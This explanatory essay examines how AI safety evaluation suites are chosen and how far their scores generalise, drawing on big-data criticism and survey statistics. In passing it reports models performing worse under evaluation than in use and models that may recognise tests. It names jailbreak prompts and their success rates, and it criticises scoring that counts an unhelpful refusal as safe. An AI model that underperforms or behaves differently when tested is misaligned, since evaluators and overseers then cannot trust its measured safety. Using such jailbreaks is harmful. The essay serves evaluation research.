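# Selection effects in AI safety evaluation suites and how far their results generalise

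## What a safety evaluation suite is and what its results can be used to claim

Companies that build large language models test them for harmful behaviour before release, and government institutes and academic researchers run their own tests. Most of this work uses evaluation suites. An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with scoring rules and running conditions, that testers use together to judge a model's safety. Developers cite the results when they argue that a model is fit for release, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. Any suite tests a small, chosen part of what a model may do once people use it, so the value of a result depends heavily on who chose that part and how.

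Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 harmful requests and reports that it is 98% safe. Each request is an item. One asks for a threatening letter to a witness, and another asks for a way into a neighbour's locked flat. The scoring rule determines which answers count as safe. Here, a second language model, called an LLM judge, marks an answer safe if the chatbot declined the request. The running conditions are whatever else could change the answer, such as the standing instructions the company places before the user's message, the language of the request, whether the chatbot has web access and how many attempts the tester makes.

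The 98% depends on all of these together. If the company swaps the judge or allows ten attempts at each request, the figure can change even though the model hasn't. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the answers of six models fixed and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions, using twelve versions. The measured harm rate on requests about copyrighted text varied by 39.6 percentage points.

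Even the unit of counting affects what a result can be used to claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines Anthropic's published figure for Claude 2 of four harmful cases among 328 test prompts. The testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the four harmful cases are prompts, not answers. Users receive answers, and no one can calculate the share of harmful answers from what Anthropic disclosed.

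### How a possible harm reaches a test

Suppose a man talks to the chatbot every evening for a month about stopping his heart medication, and its replies gradually change from caution to encouragement. He never asks for anything that looks harmful. Would the suite of 1,000 requests detect this change?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure behind the large developers' safety plans. Evaluators first list the ways a system could cause harm. They then design safer stand-in tasks for each harm, try to get the model to do those tasks, and hold back the release if it can. Every later step depends on the list, so a team thinking about hacking, biological weapons and manipulation may never test for harm to a heart patient.

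If the risk does make the list, the team needs test items. Real conversations of this kind are medically confidential, so the testers will probably write their own, based on what they imagine a patient would say. A month of conversation does not fit into one question and one answer, and a scorer that looks for refusals has nothing to detect. Cost also discourages testing long conversations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of items with a scoring method that any team can run. To keep the work affordable and automatic, they left out benchmarks that involve longer conversations or need human scorers. That was sensible for their purpose, but their data could not show a harm that appears only over many turns.

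The test environment also limits which failures can appear. The chatbot in the example remembers earlier evenings, so if testers run the model without its memory, the drift cannot build up. For systems that act as well as talk, testers usually build a sandbox, an isolated environment that imitates real systems without touching them. A failure that depends on something the sandbox lacks will not occur there.

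Rules can exclude a test item even after it has passed the earlier stages of selection. Privacy law may forbid the use of patients' messages, and a company may refuse to let outsiders test certain subjects. SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, has a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions that many testers use. According to Kaur, its developers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords from this subset because the filters on commercial models would have blocked them.

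Finally, someone has to publish the result in a usable form. Kaur looked through nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

A harm that drops out at any of these steps does not affect the score. Coverage is the share of relevant situations or risks that a suite tests at all. A selection effect is a difference between what a suite shows and what is true in use, caused by how its items or conditions were chosen. The idea is older than language models, since critics of big data had long argued that the way data is collected shapes the data.

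### Four claims from one score

"The chatbot declined 980 of these 1,000 requests" is what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call a descriptive statement in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It holds however odd the requests were. Claims that use this result to describe untested requests, or safety itself, are harder to justify. They come in four kinds, which need very different evidence: that a failure is possible, how often it occurs, that one model is safer than another, and that a failure is absent.

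**Possibility** is the easiest claim to establish. Twenty answers in the example failed. If one of them is a usable threatening letter, then the chatbot can produce threatening letters, whether the tester found the request by luck or after 400 tries. The failure must be genuine, meaning that the judge scored it correctly and it did not result from a broken test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such findings as lower bounds, meaning that the system can do at least this much. One letter does not show whether ordinary users will ever receive another.

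A claim about **frequency** needs test items that represent the deployment distribution, which is the mix of situations a released system meets, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 requests were blunt and the chatbot declined them all, while 100 were framed as fiction and it answered 20 of those. The suite's failure rate is 2%. If half of the harmful requests in real use are framed as fiction, the chatbot will fail on 10% of harmful requests. If only 1% are, it will fail on 0.2%. The difference comes entirely from how common each kind of request is. Testers can correct for this by reweighting, which counts each kind of item in proportion to its frequency in real use, but they often don't know those frequencies. All these figures are shares of harmful requests, not of all conversations, most of which contain no harmful request.

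**Ranking** models can also go wrong, because a flaw in the suite need not affect them all equally. A ranking must compare like quantities. Comparing one model after a single attack with another after fifty does not, and Chouldechova and colleagues find mismatches of this sort in well-known studies. They liken the mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

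Even with matched procedures, the order of models often depends on the suite. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where unrelated rankings would average 0.25. The benchmarks covered three different risks, though, and a model may well resist malicious web pages and still help a malicious user. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which three agent benchmarks ordered the same 18 models differently. Such disagreement does not make any of the benchmarks invalid, but a claim that one model is safer than another is incomplete unless it names the risk.

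The findings of Desai and colleagues are harder to dismiss because the researchers compared benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Model rankings often correlated only weakly among safety benchmarks with the same label. The researchers assigned these broad labels themselves, so part of the disagreement may come from different but defensible definitions of a concept such as bias. Those differences don't explain all of it, however, because model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

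A ranking claim needs agreement across reasonable suites, meaning suites that aim at the same harm with defensible items and scorers. Large gaps between models are more likely to hold across suites than small ones. When *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* varied the judge's instructions, the safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed order. This matters for release decisions because developers often argue for a release by comparing models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the "marginal" claim, that a system is at least as safe as its predecessor, as the fallback when no one can quantify absolute safety. Successive versions of a model may well have similar scores, and rankings are least stable when scores are close.

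**Absence** is the most demanding claim and the one that readers most easily take from a good score. To support it, a suite must cover a wide range of situations and of ways to bring a behaviour out. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaws on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Naptime project then tested the same model with a better scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several answers. Barnett and Thiergart report that the figure rose to 71% on the first attempt and to 100% with several. The original 5% was an accurate record of that test, but it was far below what the model could do.

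From cases like this they conclude that evaluations cannot set upper limits on what a model is able to do. Kaur objects to the pessimism that sometimes follows, and argues that a clean result can be strong evidence. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns what a model can do and the other how often it fails. If a model has zero failures on 520 independent items, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on items of that kind, under that procedure, is below 0.57%. We cannot rule out failures under a different procedure. The result is also weak evidence against rare harms, because a model that fails once in a thousand such requests would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

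Barnett and Thiergart accept one limited case in which failing to find dangerous behaviour is some evidence that attackers could not misuse a model. The evaluators must be better than any likely attacker at drawing out that behaviour, perhaps because they can test a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition.

### Why an adversarial suite need not be representative

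Many safety suites are adversarial. In red-teaming, people or automated systems look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and fixed suites often collect similar requests. These prompts are very different from ordinary requests. Kaur compared two well-known adversarial sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries.

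An unrepresentative sample suits the purpose of a safety suite. A test of average performance can use a representative sample, as *NLG Evaluation* (2026) observes, but safety testing is concerned with worst-case behaviour and behaviour under attack. A representative sample of 1,000 conversations might contain no attacks, and testers would then learn almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to them. An adversarial suite concentrates its items where failures are likely. This is an efficient way to support a claim that a failure is possible, and it does not make that claim less valid.

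The mistake is to read the pass rate as a frequency. The 98% in the invented example is neither the share of conversations that are safe nor the share of real attacks that fail. It could serve as a cautious bound if the items were at least as hard as what users will send, but that is an extra assumption, and it doesn't cover the heart patient, who sends nothing hostile. Whether adversarial suites resemble real attacks is a separate, mostly open question. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

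### The evaluation gap

The best-known official statement of the problem is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts helped to write the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Test scores often overstate a model's practical skill, but in experiments models have also done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which would hide a dangerous ability.

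One of the three main limitations the report gives is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are said to measure. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. This undermines rankings in particular, because two models may score differently only because one uses the shortcut more, even if they do not differ in any way that matters for safety.

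The second limitation is that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in use. One study the report cites trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

Thirdly, testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, a variation that is obvious in hindsight. This limitation most weakens claims that a risk is absent, and Bengio and colleagues add that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low.

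The report does not sort claims by how well they hold up despite the gap. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for cases where a model behaves differently under test and in use. A claim that a failure is possible still holds for the conditions in which testers saw it. A claim about frequency becomes weaker, but may still give a usable range if the direction of the difference is known. A claim that a failure rate is below some limit can be false even if the test result met the limit, and release decisions often depend on such limits.

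## The big-data critics' argument that data are shaped by their collection

In June 2008, *Wired* published *The End of Theory*, an essay by its editor-in-chief, Chris Anderson, on how very large datasets would change science. Anderson (2008) argued that scientists had relied on models because they had nothing better, and that companies such as Google now had enough data to do without them. "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves," he wrote. Researchers could put all their data into a large computer cluster, use statistical algorithms to find the patterns, and stop there, because correlation was enough.

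If he were right, selection effects would disappear as datasets grew to include everything. His critics explained why data always leave something out. Most of them wrote about social media, traffic and library catalogues, but their explanation also applies to tests.

Anderson's position has some merit. The geographer Rob Kitchin (2016) rejects it, but in *Big Data* he recounts a case where it worked. A retail chain searched 12 years of purchases for products that customers tended to buy together, with no theory about which ones to expect. It rearranged its products to match, and revenue rose by 16% in the first month of the trial. The chain wanted to predict what shoppers would buy in its own shops, and its records came from those same shops. Those records would have been a weaker basis for describing people who shop elsewhere.

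Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier put forward a more careful version in 2013. They acknowledged that huge datasets contain errors, but argued that a dataset covering everybody has no sampling bias, so its users can tolerate less exact measurement. That can be a sensible trade, provided the dataset does cover everybody.

### What a Twitter dataset leaves out

*Critical Questions for Big Data* (boyd and Crawford, 2012), an influential reply by two social-media researchers, uses Twitter as its main example. Scholars were using Twitter to study subjects from daily moods to political uprisings, and news reports described these studies by how many million "people" they covered.

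Who uses Twitter, and how they use it, affects which opinions reach these datasets. Some people never use Twitter, and others read it without an account. Some account holders run several accounts, some share one, and some accounts are automated and don't correspond to a person. Twitter disclosed that 40% of active users signed in only to read. If the company removes messages containing certain words before researchers receive the data, any count of topics will be wrong. Most researchers received only a feed of about 10% or 1% of public messages, and they did not know how the company selected them. The feed might have been a random sample, the first few thousand messages of each hour, or messages from one part of the network.

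boyd and Crawford conclude that the size of a dataset is meaningless unless one takes its sample into account. That is slightly too strong, because a larger sample does reduce random noise. But collecting more tweets by the same method does not recover the people that method leaves out.

The tools also influenced which questions researchers asked. Twitter and Facebook had poor archives and search functions, so scholars tended to study the latest election, disaster or television finale. boyd and Crawford add that researchers who depend on a company for access are less likely to choose questions it might dislike. They give no count of studies abandoned for this reason, so this effect is plausible but not demonstrated.

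*The Pitfalls of Using Online and Social Data in Big Data Analysis*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes Zeynep Tufekci's comparison of Twitter to a "model organism", a species that biologists study because it is convenient to keep in a laboratory. She objected that Twitter covered only a small part of the US population, about 10% at the time, and that each platform's features encourage particular habits, so findings from one may not hold on another, or offline.

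### What Kitchin means by a representation and a sample

Kitchin generalised these complaints in his 2014 article "Big Data, New Epistemologies and Paradigm Shifts", on which his 2016 chapter draws heavily. In the chapter, he writes that big data, like all data, are "both a representation and a sample". They are a sample because they cover only some of the things in the world, and a representation because they record only some features of those things. Collecting more data can add more things, but the new rows will lack the same features as the old ones unless somebody changes what the dataset records.

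He says that what ends up in a dataset depends partly on the technology and platform, the "data ontology" (the categories used to record the data) and the regulatory environment. The chapter adds the sampling frame, meaning what the instrument can record, and the context in which people generate the data.

Traffic cameras that read number plates are a good test of this list because their data are about as complete as any. Kitchin and Lauriault (2018), in *Data and Data Infrastructures*, use them to illustrate how far big data has moved beyond the old traffic survey. The cameras record every vehicle that passes, day and night, all year. But the sampling frame includes only roads where someone has installed a camera and only vehicles with plates, so cyclists are missing. Context matters too, since figures from a month of roadworks would mislead anyone planning for a normal month.

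The technology and platform used to collect data can change the data even when the underlying events stay the same. Kitchin cites a comparison of two official ways to extract messages from Twitter, one that searches past messages and one that streams new ones. The two methods gave quite different results. He also notes that ranking software strongly affects which posts people read and share, so a count of shares partly measures the software's effect.

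A data ontology can mislead even when every record is correct. For example, an analyst might use phone records to measure what sociologists call the strength of a tie between two people by how often they contact each other. By that measure, workers may appear closer to their colleagues than to their spouses. But as boyd and Crawford point out, spending more time with someone doesn't make that person more important. The analyst chose a category that doesn't fit the question, and collecting more phone records would not correct the mistake.

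The regulatory environment covers privacy, data protection and security. A national census collects answers from individuals and households, but researchers usually receive only totals, which protects confidentiality. They can therefore see that a district is poor on average, but not which of its households are not poor.

*Big Data and the Little Big Bang* (Balazka and Rodighiero, 2020) describes complete coverage as a mathematical limit that a dataset may approach but not reach. Near-complete coverage is often good enough, since a census that misses one household in a hundred is adequate for most purposes, but it would not be adequate for a study of homelessness.

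### "Raw data" and local data

Anderson's claim that the numbers speak for themselves can be true only if nobody's decisions shaped the numbers before they reached the analyst. Geoffrey Bowker, a scholar of information systems, had already rejected that idea in 2005, writing that "Raw data is both an oxymoron and a bad idea", a passage boyd and Crawford quote at the start of their article. Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson took up the phrase in 2013 and added that data are "always already cooked", which Kitchin and Lauriault quote. Gitelman's reason is that somebody must think of a thing as data before anyone can collect it, and each discipline has its own standards for doing so. For example, an epidemiologist might treat a cough in a lecture hall as a data point, while the speaker would consider it a nuisance.

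Bowker goes on to say that data should be cooked with care. He accepted preparation and wanted people to do it well, but they are unlikely to prepare data carefully while they believe the data come ready-made.

Loukissas (2016), in *Taking Big Data apart*, applies the argument to individual records. He studied the Digital Public Library of America, a website for searching more than 11 million items from libraries, archives and museums, and found that it combined collections that different people had made for different purposes. The New York Public Library's records alone contained at least 1,719 date formats. One photograph from South Carolina listed its location as "upstate", which a visitor from Boston would not understand as residents do. Loukissas therefore describes big data as agglomerations of local data.

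He disagrees with Gitelman on one point. She mainly emphasises the standards of disciplines and institutions, but many of the oddities he found had more mundane causes. Scanning software mistook the long "s" of early printed books for an "f", and programmers had shortened years to two digits when storage was expensive. A user who reads an institution's official standards will not learn about such accidents. The usual remedy, converting everything to one format, makes the collection easier to search but removes the clues to where its differences came from.

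### The same influences on a safety suite

None of these critics was writing about AI safety tests. An obvious objection to extending Kitchin's list to an evaluation suite is that a suite of 1,000 requests is not big data. It is closer to what Kitchin calls small data, a modest collection designed to answer a particular question. He thinks well of such collections because researchers can tailor them to what they want to know.

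The critics' argument still applies to safety evaluation suites, because Kitchin's statement is about all data, large or small. Anyone who concludes "this model is safe" from a score on 1,000 requests is also repeating the old claim that the data are complete.

Suppose a company builds an evaluation suite for its chatbot, using user complaints as the sampling frame. People complain when a chatbot insults them or refuses a reasonable request. A heart patient might be pleased with the chatbot's advice and file no complaint, even if the advice was dangerous, so the suite would omit his case.

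The technology used for testing also limits what the data include. The testers type each request and send it through a programming interface, while many customers speak to the chatbot on their phones, so the test omits the misheard drug names and half-finished sentences that the chatbot receives in use. The test items also lack context. The complaints date from one spring, so they don't include a fraud that spreads in the summer, and an item asking about a lethal dose doesn't indicate whether a nurse or a person in crisis is asking.

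In a safety evaluation, the ontology is the scoring rule, which defines what counts as safe. If every refusal counts as safe, then refusing to tell someone how to help a friend who has overdosed is a success, and adding more items like this would raise the score. The regulatory environment also shapes the data, since privacy rules might remove every complaint that mentions illness.

Several of these influences can hide the same failure. The heart patient did not complain, but even if he had, the privacy rule or the scoring rule could still have kept his case from affecting the score. A company that corrected only one of these problems would see no change in its score and might conclude that the problem did not matter.

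### The museum of everything

The best-known version of this argument about AI tests comes from machine-learning researchers and linguists. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) draws on a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are divided arbitrarily, with one for carrots and another for tall things. At the end, Grover opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

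Raji and colleagues examine how the contents were chosen for two benchmarks that many researchers treated as measures of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. GLUE is a set of language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. The GLUE team collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then discarded tasks largely for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward file formats, or too little room for models to improve. Eight or nine tasks remained, all in English, and none tested pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on the situation in which someone speaks.

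ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database that other researchers had built for another purpose. A later analysis traced 45% of the images to the United States, about 1% to China and 1.2% to India. When another group searched for pictures in Hindi instead of English, the results looked very different not only for "wedding" but also for "spice".

Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, which concerns how well a dataset and its scoring method represent what a researcher claims to measure. They object to calling a benchmark "general", though not to benchmarks as such, and they think that enlarging a benchmark will not make it general.

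The comparison with a museum overreaches in suggesting that a benchmark must fail because it is finite, as the museum does. A poll of 1,000 voters can describe an electorate quite well if the pollster draws them at random from a complete list. No such list exists for the tasks that make up language understanding, so GLUE's creators asked colleagues what seemed interesting. There is no complete list of possible harms for safety either. A company with a released chatbot can draw at random from real conversations, so it is somewhat better placed to estimate how often a harm it can already recognise occurs.

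Averaging scores across tasks is a separate problem, because the same score can be adequate for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, while someone who intends to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. A safety suite that averages its pass rate on rude jokes with its pass rate on poison recipes can obscure this difference.

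How much of this applies to safety suites depends on what their users claim. Raji and colleagues recommend alternatives including audits, adversarial tests and separate results for different groups of people. A suite that tests whether a chatbot will write threatening letters is close to what they recommend, provided its users claim no more than that. Nearly every objection they raise against GLUE also applies to a single "safety score".

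### From a shaped dataset to a wrong conclusion

All data are shaped by someone's choices, including the data behind conclusions that nobody doubts, so pointing out those choices is not enough to refute a conclusion. To show that a particular conclusion is wrong, a critic needs to know the direction of the distortion and at least roughly how large it is.

Whether the traffic cameras' failure to record cyclists matters depends on the claim being made. It does not affect a claim that lorry traffic on the ring road has doubled. But if many people have switched to bicycles, it could reverse a claim that fewer people now travel into the centre.

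It can be hard to tell which way a suite is biased even when it is clear how the data were collected. The suite made from complaints leaves out contented users who are coming to harm, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. It also over-represents conversations that went badly, which makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Knowing that the suite was made from complaints isn't enough to tell which effect is larger. Statisticians can often estimate the net effect if they know enough about how the items were chosen and how failures vary among them.

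Researchers sometimes do not know enough about how their data were collected. An academic whom the Oxford Internet Institute interviewed about Twitter research noted that over 40% of account holders had never sent a tweet and that the top 15% of users wrote 85% of them. He said nobody can calculate a margin of error from such data, because the users are not a random sample of any wider population. In that situation, the critics' argument is enough to defeat a confident claim about the public, but not to establish the opposite claim.

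A good next step is to compare the data with data that other people collected differently. National statistical agencies have tested whether big data sources could be used in official reporting, for instance whether card payments could measure household spending. Kitchin and Lauriault report that such sources could add to existing methods but not replace them, for reasons including quality, completeness and privacy. In a blog post about his article, Kitchin (2014) had already predicted that big data would widen the range of evidence available to researchers without fully replacing smaller studies.

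The critics reply to the demand for direction and size that measuring a distortion requires categories, and that the categories may hide what is missing. In an example from Loukissas, the Smithsonian historian Marya McQuirter searched the museum's catalogue for the words "black" and "white". Searching for "black" brought up many African-American artists, because the museum records when an artist identifies as black. Searching for "white" brought up almost nothing about race apart from some material on white supremacy, although most artists whose work the museum shows are white. The catalogue has no field that someone could count to measure how far white artists dominate the collection.

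Safety suites can miss cases in the same way. Suppose the company sorts real conversations into violence, fraud and weapons, and then reweights its test results to match each category's share. This corrects the balance among the three categories but doesn't account for the heart patient, whose conversation belongs to none of them, and the company can't tell from its figures that he is missing.

This reply is strong against anyone who checks a suite using only the suite's own categories, but it does not show that the distortion cannot be measured. ImageNet's labels did not record where a photograph came from, but researchers found the shortage of Indian and Chinese images by using separate location data. Loukissas himself recommends collecting "counter-data". For the chatbot, a company might ask a few doctors to read several hundred whole conversations, with the users' consent and without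 a checklist, and write down whatever worries them.

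## How selective testing produces statistical error

To tell whether a suite's score is too high or too low, a tester needs to know how common each situation is in deployment and in the suite, and how often the model fails in it.

Let x stand for a situation, such as a user asking a chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. Write p(x) for the share of real use that x makes up, q(x) for its share of the suite's items, and f(x) for the probability that the model fails in it. Then

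suite rate = Σ q(x) f(x)

deployment rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

where Σ means adding up over all situations. Both lines use the same f, which assumes that the model behaves under test as it does in use. A model that recognises tests may break that assumption.

### The error as a covariance

Suppose that every situation in the suite also occurs in deployment, so that we can divide by p(x). The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how heavily the suite samples a situation relative to deployment. A ratio of 60 means the situation is 60 times as common in the suite as in deployment, and a ratio of 0 means the suite leaves it out.

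Since q(x) equals p(x)w(x), the suite rate is Σ p(x) w(x) f(x), which is the average of w × f over real use. The average of w alone over real use is Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x) = 1, because the suite's shares add up to one. Multiplying the deployment rate by this average therefore changes nothing, and we can write

suite rate − deployment rate = average of (w × f) − (average of w) × (average of f)

The right-hand side is by definition the covariance of w and f under p, which is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. So a suite overstates the failure rate if it over-represents situations in which the model fails often, and understates it if it over-represents situations in which the model rarely fails. The error is zero if the model fails equally often everywhere, or if how heavily the suite samples a situation is uncorrelated with how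 often the model fails there, even if the suite is unrepresentative in other ways.

The formula needs the condition about deployment because some automated attacks use strings of gibberish that no ordinary user would type. If no one ever sends these strings, failures on them raise the suite rate but do not correspond to any failures in use. The formula still holds when the suite omits a real situation, since w is zero there, but nobody can calculate the covariance because f has not been measured for that situation.

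Here is an invented chatbot with three kinds of conversation.

| Kind of conversation | Share of use (p) | Share of suite (q) | q/p | Failure rate (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| Health advice | 9% | 30% | 3.3 | 2% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 1% | 60% | 60 | 10% |

The suite rate is 0.01% + 0.6% + 6%, or 6.61%. The deployment rate is 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.1%, or 0.37%. The covariance is the difference, 6.24 percentage points, and the suite rate is about 18 times the deployment rate. The company would also prioritise the wrong problem if it relied on the suite, because disguised requests cause nine-tenths of the failures there but only about a quarter in use, where health advice causes about half.

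### Reweighting and its limits

If the company knows how common each kind of conversation is, it can reweight the suite's results. In the example, weighting each kind by its share of use instead of its share of the suite gives exactly 0.37%.

Reweighting gives an exact result here only because the example supplies the true failure rate for each category. In practice, evaluators have to estimate those rates, sometimes from very few items. If this suite has 1,000 items, only 100 of them are everyday questions. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 fails, which makes the reweighted estimate about 0.28%. If one does fail, the measured rate for everyday questions is 1% and the estimate rises to about 1.18%. The company's measured rate for everyday questions, which make up nine-tenths of real use, therefore depends on whether a single item fails. Adding more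 disguised requests would not make that rate more reliable.

A more serious problem is that reweighting corrects the balance between categories but not the mix within each category, where the same covariance also causes error. Suppose the suite's health items are all single questions, which fail 2% of the time, while half of real health conversations run over many evenings and fail 10% of the time. The true failure rate for health advice is then 6%, and the overall failure rate in deployment is 0.73%, about twice the reweighted estimate, even though the company has every category's share right.

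Failure rates can differ widely within one test category. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million ChatGPT conversations in *WildChat*, from users who agreed to share them in return for free access. They counted how often people pasted in seven popular "jailbreaks", texts meant to get round a model's restrictions, and treated an attempt as successful if an automatic filter flagged the answer as toxic. The success rate was 16% for "Do Anything Now", 71% for "JailMommy" and about 52% across all 9,845 uses of the seven prompts. A suite whose jailbreak category contained only "Do Anything Now" would give a rate of 16%, and knowing exactly how common jailbreaks are would not correct that. Part of the gap may come from the filters, because several of the other prompts ask for pornography, which is easy to flag.

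How often people use a given prompt can also change after the test. Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online, so a prompt that hardly anyone uses during testing may be common a month later.

Reweighting is no help with situations that have no test items, such as the heart patient's conversations, but a tester can still calculate how far off the result might be. Suppose that a share u of real use falls outside the suite, and that the tested part fails at rate d. The tested part contributes (1 − u)d to the true failure rate. The untested part contributes nothing if it never fails and u if it always fails, so the true rate lies between

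(1 − u)d and (1 − u)d + u

With u = 5% and d = 0.1%, the range runs from 0.095% to 5.095%, a more than 50-fold difference. The width of the range is always u, so testing the other 95% of use more thoroughly does not narrow it.

The upper limit is pessimistic, since few systems fail in every untested conversation. If the company could show that untested conversations fail at most one time in ten, the limit would fall to about 0.6%. But the evidence for this has to come from outside the suite. It is also hard to estimate u, because it includes whatever the company has not thought of.

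### What zero failures can establish

Even a test with no failures only limits how high the failure rate could be. If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance that it passes n independent random trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a limit of 0.1%, while a limit of one in a million would require about 3 million.

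This result applies only to the population from which the tester drew the trials. Suppose the 3,000 trials were a random sample of the 95% of use that the company knows how to test. The 0.1% limit then takes the place of d above, and the failure rate over all use could still be as high as 5.095%. If the company ran 3 million clean trials instead, that upper limit would still be just over 5%.

Many suites consist of requests their developers thought to write, not a random sample of real requests. The items may also be closely related. A team might write 20 templates and fill each with 50 different names or drugs to make 1,000 items. If items from the same template tend to pass or fail together, the suite provides only about 20 independent trials. With no observed failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then about 14%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent items.

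Scoring errors also raise the upper limit on the failure rate. If an LLM judge misses half of all failures and finds none in n tests, the rate of failures it can detect is at most 3/n, and the actual failure rate is at most 6/n.

### Why a very large sample can still mislead

The big-data critics warned that size does not make up for a biased way of collecting data. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much size is worth in such cases. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, begins from the same kind of covariance as the one above and rewrites it for a dataset that records n members of a population of N:

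sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary across the population. The middle term shrinks as the dataset includes more of the population, and reaches zero when it includes everyone. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a member's answer and whether the dataset records that member. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded answers are true.

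Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ small, typically around 1/√N. Other ways of collecting data do not, and even a ρ that looks negligible can then cause a large error. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. If a survey with the same ρ collected responses from 1% of the electorate, about 2.3 million people, and support were evenly split, 0.95% of Trump's supporters would respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The survey would understate his support by about 2.5 percentage points while reporting a margin of error of 0.06 points. A random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate.

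*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern in a later poll, from the 2024 election, by comparing its state estimates with the results. For Trump's vote, the errors in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, were within the range expected from random sampling. In the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, the estimates were off by more than ten standard errors. The estimates for Kamala Harris had the same problem, but in fewer states and to a lesser degree.

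The best-documented case concerns COVID-19 vaccination. In early 2021, several surveys asked US adults whether they had received a first dose, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three of the surveys against that count. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round, and an Axios-Ipsos poll had about 1,000.

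By mid-May, Delphi-Facebook's estimate was 17 percentage points too high and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high, while the small poll was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Delphi-Facebook estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. Putting its figures into Meng's identity gives a ρ of only about 0.01. The CDC's count also had errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it was 5% or 10% too high or too low, and the large surveys still did badly.

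All three surveys had already reweighted their answers. Delphi-Facebook did not adjust for education or race, and people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, were badly under-represented. But these missing adjustments do not fully explain the errors, because Household Pulse adjusted for both and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Within each demographic group, the people who answered probably differed from those who did not, perhaps in politics or in whether they lived in the countryside. An evaluation suite has the same weakness if its health items do not resemble real health conversations.

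Reweighting also reduces precision. By the standard formula given by Bradley and colleagues, the 1,000 items in the chatbot example are only as precise after reweighting as about 123 equally weighted items. Reweighting is still worthwhile there because it removes a much larger error than it adds.

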